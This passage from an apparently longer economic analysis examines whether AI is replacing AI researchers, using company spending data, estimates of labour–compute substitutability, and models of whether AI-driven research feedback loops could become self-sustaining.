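Stock-based pay is a less reliable sign than salary of what managers thought an extra employee would add. It is a real cost to the other shareholders, but the expense depends on what the shares are worth, and Anthropic's valuation was climbing steeply. EconoTimes reports that stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million, and that Anthropic attributed both increases to headcount growth. If stock-based pay had stayed at its 2025 total, personnel's share of the combined spending would have fallen from 19% to 12%.

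The other is the growth in sales staff. Researchers' share of research spending fell if their part of the company's pay bill shrank by more than about a sixth. A drop from 60% of the pay bill to 50%, for example, would have left their share of research spending unchanged at 21%. Judging by the job postings, a drop of that size is quite possible.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The 21% figure rests on an assumed pay split and covers a different set of costs, so the difference between the two is not evidence of a trend.

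### OpenAI's spending on AI labour

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. That increase means very little without the level of the share, which could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. If a company divides its spending well, using 10% more AI labour would add at most 0.1% to research in the first case and at most 5% in the second. These are upper limits because the shares count only compute, and the company also spends money on people.

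This share rose 100-fold in six months and can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% at the start of 2026. That rise means it doubled every 27 days, which can't go on for long. The rate roughly agrees with a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* that coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers had recently been doubling about every month.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average was therefore above $940 a day (a tenth of $7,000 plus four tenths of $600), or $235,000 over 250 working days. The inference presumably cost OpenAI less than that to provide, but if customers would have bought the same capacity, OpenAI gave up the full customer price by using it internally.

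For comparison, Anthropic's annualised personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were at least $1.2 million per employee, even when divided by the larger September headcount. The comparison mixes two companies, and OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, but it suggests that in August people still cost more than the AI labour they used, perhaps by a wide margin. If the cost of that AI labour had kept doubling every month, it would have closed a fivefold gap within three months.

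OpenAI also reports that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a researcher's, the task model's threshold α*, above which people and AI become perfect substitutes, would be 76% of tasks. But running time is a poor measure of researcher-equivalents, because an eight-hour run counts as a full day even if a person would have finished the work in one hour or nobody needed it.

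The large rise in AI's share of spending is more informative. If AI labour had only become cheaper at the tasks it already did, and σ were below 1, its share would have fallen, because people would have stayed scarce and taken most of the budget. So σ is above 1, AI became able to do new tasks, or researchers were late to adopt tools that were already worthwhile. Willison (2026) noticed that daily spending for the median researcher at OpenAI held at around $150 from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that employees had got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, new abilities explain at least the latest jump, and the rise in spending doesn't require σ to be above 1.

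### Very high pay for a few people

AI companies also compete hard for the best researchers. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep elite researchers. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* takes pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as a sign that talent limits AI companies.

Such packages can make sense because compute budgets are so large. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in half a year, or about $12 billion a year. A researcher whose judgement makes that compute 1% more productive is worth almost $120 million a year. Her value grows with the compute budget, even if AI systems do all the coding and run all the experiments. High pay at the top is therefore good evidence that excellent judgement and compute are complements,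 but much weaker evidence about whether ordinary researchers and AI labour are.

Top researchers' pay may also exceed the value they add to AI research as a whole. A company that hires a rival's best researcher gains her knowledge and deprives the rival of it, so it may pay her more than her research is worth to the field.

Less exceptional specialists earn far less. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic advertised jobs for experts on preventing harmful uses of its models, with salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s. These are not typical research jobs, but they show that a famous pay package is a poor guide to what the rest of the staff earn.

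If AI takes over the work that beginners used to do, demand for junior staff could fall while pay at the top rises. There is little public evidence on this. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a survey of openings at AI safety organisations, found that only 11 of 69 roles stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. Anthropic's job board had a similarly small share of early-career roles. We can't tell from a single snapshot whether such roles used to be more common.

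OpenAI has clearer evidence that AI is replacing people in one kind of work, helping colleagues with technical problems. Posts in a main internal support channel have fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. Attendance has also declined in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. In the task model, this kind of move makes researchers more valuable.

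### How a change of regime would appear in the accounts

If AI began to replace researchers in general, research output would keep growing while people's share of the research budget shrank and extra hires added little to output. All three signs would have to appear together to indicate replacement, because each alone has other explanations.

People's share of spending can fall simply because a company buys more chips for experiments, without AI replacing anyone. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while its headcount has grown 2.7-fold. The cost per employee would have to rise about 50% a year for staff to keep a constant share of combined spending on staff and compute. Spending on people should therefore be compared with spending on AI labour, excluding compute for experiments and final training runs. Even then, people's share can fall while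 each researcher becomes more valuable. In the task model, this happens until AI can do about two thirds of the work.

Output per person can't replace the missing test of how much extra hires add, because it is an average. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that revenue per employee over twelve months had risen from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Both averages could have risen this much even if the last thousand people Anthropic hired had added nothing.

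To learn what extra researchers would add, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same compute. A low answer could mean that AI has started to replace researchers or that the team is already too large. Philip Trammell, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), argues that work on AI may be hard to divide, coordinate and recombine. If so, a team can be too large whether or not it uses AI. Asking managers what they would gain from spending the same money on AI labour would help separate these explanations. If neither more people nor more agents would help, the team is too large or short of compute. If agents would help much more than people, AI has started to replace extra researchers.

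Hiring may not fall as soon as AI can replace researchers. A company may keep researchers it hardly needs so that rivals can't have them. It may also go on hiring people it expects to need only briefly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to close the loop of AI improving AI, based on the belief that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily afford researchers who would be useful for only a year or two.

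Ordinary researchers' pay might react sooner. Once AI can do the work of an additional researcher, pay offers to new hires would start to fall along with the price of inference, even if the most sought-after researchers still earned fortunes.

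## Whether computing power becomes the limit when AI replaces researchers

A company whose AI can do everything its researchers do can expand its research staff by running more agents. But it still has to find out which of their ideas work, and for that it needs chips. AI can therefore replace people perfectly and still be a complement to computing power. In symbols, research effort is

R = F(E, L + K),

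where people (L) and AI labour (K) add up to one quantity, research labour, and E is experiment compute. Once AI does most of the work, the elasticity of substitution (σ) that matters is the one between research labour and experiments.

Agents also run on the chips that experiments need. Suppose a laboratory uses 20 of its 100 chips for agents and 80 for experiments, and every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size. If a new model lets each chip do ten times as much agent work, the laboratory needs only 2.4 chips for agents. It can move the rest to experiments and run 22% more of them. Even if agents needed no chips, the gain would be only 25%.

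If agents could make up for missing experiments, perhaps by predicting which ones would fail, the laboratory would instead give agents more of the chips. OpenAI's recent shift of research compute towards coding inference fits that pattern, but agents' new abilities could explain the shift even if σ is low.

### What past budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), and assumed that people did all the research in those years.

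Wages and compute prices identify σ because a company that minimises its costs uses more of whatever has become relatively cheap. If w is the cost of a researcher and p the price of a unit of computing, then

ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p).

Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ, the slope of that relationship, is 2.58, which would make computing and researchers strong substitutes.

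Their alternative counts experiments instead of units of computing. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the company's largest training runs, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. This gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

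A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce such different answers. Suppose the price of compute relative to a researcher halves, the number of researchers doubles, and both research compute and the largest training run grow twelvefold.

| | Units of computing | Experiments of frontier size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price relative to a researcher | halves | rises 6-fold |
| Number per researcher | rises 6-fold | halves |
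| Spending relative to researchers' pay | rises 3-fold | rises 3-fold |
| Implied σ | 2.6 | 0.4 |

A company's spending can shift from researchers to compute whether the two are substitutes or complements. If compute got cheaper and the company bought more of it in place of researchers' work, that suggests they are substitutes. If each useful experiment got more expensive and the company paid more because it couldn't do without experiments, that suggests they are complements.

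The data can't show which description is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute went to research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the alternative regression, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is no reason to trust the estimate. The estimate then depends only on how headcount changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and headcount hardly changed. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

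The baseline estimate is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. An estimate of 0.89 implies that labour and compute are complements, yet they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. The alternative estimate never rises above 0.13.

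Suppose AI does nearly all the research, AI labour rises a hundredfold and experiment compute stays fixed. If labour and experiments start with equal weights, the estimates imply the following increases in research effort.

| σ | Source of the estimate | Research effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | Baseline | 35 times as high |
| 1.49 | Baseline, 2020 onwards | 22 times |
| 0.89 | Baseline, different compute prices | 7 times |
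| 0 | Frontier-size experiments (−0.10, rounded to zero) | unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu also work out when research with a fixed stock of chips would accelerate without limit. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's exponent has to exceed 1, so with an exponent of one third, r would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, research can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as it advances. Human researchers alone would then be enough to cause this acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

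### How companies use their research compute

Better data on research compute have since become available. Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate OpenAI's 2024 spending. It put compute for research and development at $5 billion, and final training runs at about a tenth of that. The cost of the most expensive run, for GPT-4.5, is uncertain. Epoch AI's ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

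Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent more than 20 times as much as either Chinese company. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

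Besides experiments, the rest of the spending includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

Companies behind the frontier offer a rough test of whether knowledge can replace experiments. They can learn which ideas work from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models, so they should be able to skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, since it uses a larger share of its computing power for final training runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

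Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training, but at OpenAI, everything other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. This error would be harmless if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, because it would change only the constant term in the regression. But the ratio can change quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

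The large share of spending on experiments shows that companies expect an additional chip to be very valuable. We can't infer σ from this share, and σ determines how that value changes as labour becomes abundant.

Treating the stock of chips as fixed is also a simplification. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If σ were zero, tripling experiment compute would allow research effort to triple at most, even if AI labour grew a hundredfold. That growth in compute could be difficult to sustain. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that the total build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue.

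### Gains that appear only at large scale

Whether experiments have to grow with the largest models depends on how well small experiments predict results in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most valuable improvements look modest at small scale. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main inventions and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

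At the smallest scale, all the inventions Gundlach and colleagues tested cut the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9 when combined. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so they partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements the team didn't test, including better training data, raises the total to about 76, or 1.5-fold a year over eleven years.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments, its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target accuracy rose. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. Companies gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting the rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold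 gain in total, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Better settings for the LSTM might also shrink the gap, and Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale one up. But the advantage also grew within the range they tested, so the extrapolation alone doesn't explain the growth.

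A shortage of chips could then hold back algorithmic progress in two ways. A company with a fixed compute budget would gain less from inventions that pay off mainly at larger scale. It might also never discover them, because an algorithm that helps a very large model may do nothing for a small one or even make it worse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

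The way people measure algorithmic progress also hides how much of it depends on compute. If a company invents nothing and trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, the model's efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays the same relative to an ordinary Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scale but offer another explanation. They give an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

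C = min(A, T) × T.

With T fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and capability can never exceed T². That would severely limit self-improvement on fixed chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing, which made those algorithms worth looking for. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more chips than anyone owned, and couldn't have tested them. If the number of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

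The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this, since its contestants made a small model train 32 times as fast in about two years. Part of the speedup came from using the chips more efficiently, which Gundlach and colleagues don't count, and the original code left a lot of room for improvement. Still, the speedup is hard to reconcile with the idea that small-scale progress is inherently slow.

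### Reasons to expect a looser limit

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the fullest case that compute won't stop an acceleration early on. He responds to sceptics who apply to AI research the values of σ estimated for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy, such as about 0.7 for US manufacturing. The table shows what different values of σ imply when labour and compute have equal weights.

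| σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | none |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers could improve algorithms faster by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, thinking of much better ideas and optimising every piece of software. A washing-machine factory has few such opportunities, so estimates of σ from manufacturing are probably too low for AI research. He settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1.

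Even Davidson thinks labour and compute are probably complements, but he disagrees with the sceptics about how soon a shortage of compute would matter. Within his range, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research six to ten times, so the exact value makes little difference at first. With 100,000 times the labour, the largest speed-up in his range is 16 times the smallest.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. Anthropic's accounts imply that compute made up at least 65% of its research spending in the first half of 2026. Not all of that compute was for experiments, but if experiments had a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 would fall from 32 to 7.6. Davidson would then have to accept a ceiling he considers implausible or move his estimate of σ closer to 1.

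His doubts about using estimates of σ from the rest of the economy are well founded. In the studies behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while the argument about AI involves a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems could become smarter and faster too. A survey that Davidson cites does address the effect of better researchers, but it is weak evidence because it consists of guesses by eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

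Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they can only find out whether a new way of doing research works by running experiments.

His most important reply is that experiments can get smaller. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. This gain disappears in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, because better algorithms also raise the effective size of the largest training run, and experiments have to grow with it.

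Davidson objects that if this assumption were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so those chips can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could a decade ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. Later results from Gundlach and colleagues make this argument less convincing. If most of the measured progress came from a couple of inventions that became more valuable as compute grew, measured progress could stay fast even while discoveries were slowing down.

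Davidson also argues that AI can improve in several ways and needs only one that isn't short of compute. Better tools and prompts for a finished model, for instance, don't require a large training run. This helps for as long as that approach has improvements left, but agents can run out of them early. In METR's expenditure-horizon test, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, where a full experiment takes only minutes. Their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on inference and chips, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it suggests that those agents ran short of good ideas before they ran short of computing power.

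Davidson very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The usual economic estimates of σ would imply a far lower chance.

### Experiments that could measure the limit

More regressions on company budgets are unlikely to help much while nobody outside the companies knows how they divide those budgets. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, using AI instead of people to make this cheaper. Their survey of research managers would be cheaper still, and could ask about doubling compute as well as researchers.

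However, doubling an input reveals little about σ. With equal weights, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58. No manager's guess is precise enough to tell these apart, and a trial would need a very large number of teams. A tenfold change would be much more informative, and a laboratory could make one without buying chips, by cutting some teams' compute by 90% and leaving their labour unchanged. Their output would fall to 18% of its former level if σ is 0.5, to 32% if it is 1 and to 46% if it is 2.58. The trial would have to last long enough for the teams to adapt, since it should also measure how well they learn to work with fewer chips.

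Other experiments could test how far small-scale results carry over to large models. Researchers would look for improvements using only small runs, then test the best ones at increasing scales. They would also scale up some changes that had looked useless in the small runs, because the experiment would otherwise miss any algorithm that works only at scale.

Researchers could also separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't attempt. If most past gains came from data, agents that excel at designing algorithms might speed up progress less than the historical record suggests.

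Testing an improvement at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. But those companies do these runs anyway. Before each one, they could record how much they expect each change to help, based on their small experiments, then check those predictions against the finished model.

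## How fast AI progresses while people are still needed

AI that can do only part of the research still speeds it up, and faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Whether this loop strengthens or fades depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that in mid-2026 the loop was probably still too weak to keep accelerating by itself. Tadepalli finds the question too close to call. Jones and Tonetti, who study the whole economy, expect an acceleration that takes decades.

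### How strong the loop has to be

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency rises, with no more researchers and no more chips. That happens if

r × ε × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, ε is the proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes one unit more capable, and c is the capability gained per unit of efficiency.

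The condition follows from the idea production function, in which efficiency A grows at the rate R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort. A 1% rise in efficiency makes ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. But it also makes AI more capable, which raises research effort by ε × c % and therefore the growth rate by λ × ε × c %. Growth speeds up if λ × ε × c > β, which is the same as r × ε × c > 1, since r = λ/β.

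Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set r at 1, because efficiency, staff and chips have all grown roughly threefold a year. They set c at 6.5, the number of ECI points models have gained when training compute rose by a factor of e (about 2.7). This assumes that better algorithms and more compute raise the score equally, which may not hold if the best algorithms work only at large scale.

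With these values, ε has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by 15%. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at 15% per point roughly doubles research effort. When r is 1, doubling research effort is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to happen as quickly as the last.

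### Whether it was strong enough by mid-2026

Nobody has measured ε directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported, effort rose by ln(4)/16, or about 9%, per point, which is well below 15%.

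That conclusion is sensitive to r. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 1.89 for language models. With that value, the threshold would fall to 1/(1.89 × 6.5), or about 8% per point, and the fourfold uplift would just exceed it. The table repeats the calculation for smaller uplifts.

| Uplift gained over 16 points | Rise in effort per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 1.89 | Long-run growth compared with no loop, if r = 1 |
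| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.4 times |
| 2.5 | 5.7% | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.06 | 2.3 times |

The last column matters because a loop weaker than 1 still speeds up progress. If the numbers of researchers and chips keep growing, each round of improvement produces another 0.56 times as large, and the rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3 times the original growth. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a loop well below 1. With such a loop, progress would speed up and then settle at a faster pace.

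The fourfold uplift is probably too high to use here, even setting aside the doubts about the survey. It describes people's output, while ε concerns total research effort, which also depends on experiments. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, quadrupling the output of labour only doubles research effort, which moves Anthropic to the first row. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

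However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think ε is rising, so the calculation is better evidence about 2025 than about the present. For example, if uplift went from 1 to 2 over the first twelve points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would be the same, but the recent gain would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold.

A second way to estimate ε is from spending. If a more capable model is worth a certain amount of extra AI labour, ε equals that amount multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues take from older studies an estimate that one ECI point is worth 15–30% more AI labour. Even at 30%, AI labour would have to be half of all research spending for ε to reach 0.15. If r is 1.89, about a quarter would be enough. OpenAI's coding inference was growing so fast in the first half of 2026 that its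 share of spending could have reached either level or stayed far below both. This method also misses much of the gain when a model takes over a task that no amount of the old model's labour could do, because it counts a better model only as more of the same work.

All of these calculations hold the number of chips constant, but more capable AI also earns money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the strength of the core loop. If the core loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. A company could supply that through training compute alone if its budget rose by about 7% for each ECI point and its compute accumulated in proportion to its budget. An increase of 7% is not much for companies whose revenue has been tripling every year. But these loops are slower than the core loop,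 and investors pay for most of the chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending results from an extra ECI point.

### Growth spurts

A feedback loop that is strong enough to accelerate AI progress today may weaken later. AI will very probably help with some parts of training a model more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

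In their example, a system needs two algorithms that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that algorithm 1% more efficient makes the whole system 0.5% more efficient. After a tenfold improvement, the algorithm accounts for only a small part of the computing, so another 1% adds only 0.09%. The feedback loop is then less than a fifth as strong as it was at first, even if AI is still as good at improving the algorithm.

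The spurt can at most double the system's efficiency. At the threefold annual growth used in the calibration, ordinary progress would take about seven and a half months to do the same. Another spurt could begin once AI learned to improve the second algorithm. Someone watching a company's efficiency during a spurt would see a real acceleration and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to continue for years.

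An acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. The loop needs AI to get better at improving algorithms, and AI could do so without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. They expect the fastest progress in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and slower progress in messier fields. The loop could then be well above 1 inside a laboratory while having little effect on the rest of the economy.

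### Two conditions instead of one

A new model can raise research effort by doing tasks that AI couldn't do before or by supplying more labour for tasks it could already do. Cunningham and colleagues' ε covers both effects. Tadepalli separates them and finds that self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because neither can substitute for the other.

If AI labour gets cheaper very quickly but the share of tasks that only people can do hardly shrinks, those tasks limit how much research gets done. If instead AI takes over one task after another but each chip supplies no more AI labour than before, the same AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. A laboratory with one unit of researchers and nine units of AI labour can then never produce more than ten units of research. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, this fixed amount of effort yields slower and slower growth. Tadepalli compares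 cheaper AI labour to population growth because it adds researchers rather than widening what each of them can do.

For an acceleration to last, every doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both the ceiling and the supply of AI labour. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings the capability return in the first case and the efficiency return in the second:

capability return = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / [(1−σ) × growth rate of research effort],

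efficiency return = (growth rate of AI labour per chip) / (growth rate of research effort).

Both have to exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The factor 1−σ appears because the ceiling rises faster than the human-only share shrinks, and this effect is greater when tasks are easier to substitute for each other.

### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

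The human-only share is hard to measure because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast this share shrinks. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 data, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

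If a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, the automated share of research is the fraction of research hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. Tadepalli estimates that fraction by fitting a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). On METR's tasks longer than four hours, k is 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore multiplies the share of hours that still needs humans by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, a reduction of about 60%.

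Tasks longer than four hours account for about 74% of the hours in METR's timed tasks. Starting from that figure, the formula gives the shares below. The last column shows the most research people could do with unlimited AI labour, using Tadepalli's σ of 0.61.

| Time horizon | Human-only share | Ceiling, relative to people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 74% | 2.2 |
| 8 hours | 30% | 22 |
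| 16 hours | 12% | 230 |
| 32 hours | 5% | 2,300 |

These levels are hard to believe for a real laboratory. They imply that a model with a 16-hour horizon could do 88% of research without people, yet in August 2026 Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research. Extending the horizon from four hours to sixteen would also raise the ceiling a hundredfold, while the largest uplift Anthropic's staff have reported is fourfold. A shortage of AI labour could explain part of the gap in output, but it can't explain why people still direct most of the work. More likely, a model that succeeds at half of METR's tasks of a given length is still far from able to take over real research tasks of that length.

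Tadepalli's conditions depend only on how fast the human-only share shrinks, which this problem affects less. Horizons at an 80% success rate have doubled as quickly as horizons at 50%, so a stricter standard would lower the automated share without changing its trend. But the trend applies to real research only if real research is harder than METR's tasks by a constant factor. METR's tasks are scored automatically and need little outside context. If AI is improving faster at such tasks than at the rest of research, the human-only share is shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

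The value of k is also uncertain. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour gives a k of 0.52, which means each doubling removes 30% of the remaining work. Tasks from METR's first trial with open-source programmers give a k of 1.87, which means each doubling removes 73%. None of these sets of tasks is a sample of AI researchers' everyday work.

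### What the simulations found

Some of the growth in time horizons comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the number of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and counts only that part. The table compares each rate of improvement with the rate needed for a lasting acceleration. All rates are continuous rates per year.

| | Actual rate | Rate required | Return | 95% interval | Simulations with a return above 1 |
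| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinking of the human-only share | 1.16 | 0.34 | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Growth of AI labour per chip | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |

Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range of plausible values 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

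The capability return is 3.45 in the main estimate, but its median in the simulations is only 2.01, because most of the values Tadepalli allows for k and σ are lower than the ones in the main estimate. The condition doesn't depend on tasks being easy to substitute, since the return would still be 1.35 if σ were zero and the other inputs were unchanged.

The result for efficiency is less clear, and it depends on estimates that differ widely. The most relevant estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models, has AI labour per chip growing 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest among three estimates for training. One of these, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, puts growth at about 9% a year. Using that estimate alone would give an efficiency return of 0.1, while using only the price data would give 1.36.

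The figure for research effort is just as important. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Counting experiment compute as a research input raises the growth of effort and lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold. Tadepalli also notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would raise the return to 4.4. That return is far outside the range in the simulations, and the 23% figure covers more companies than those at the frontier. But total headcount at the frontier companies includes many sales staff, so their research effort could be growing by much less than 2.4-fold a year.

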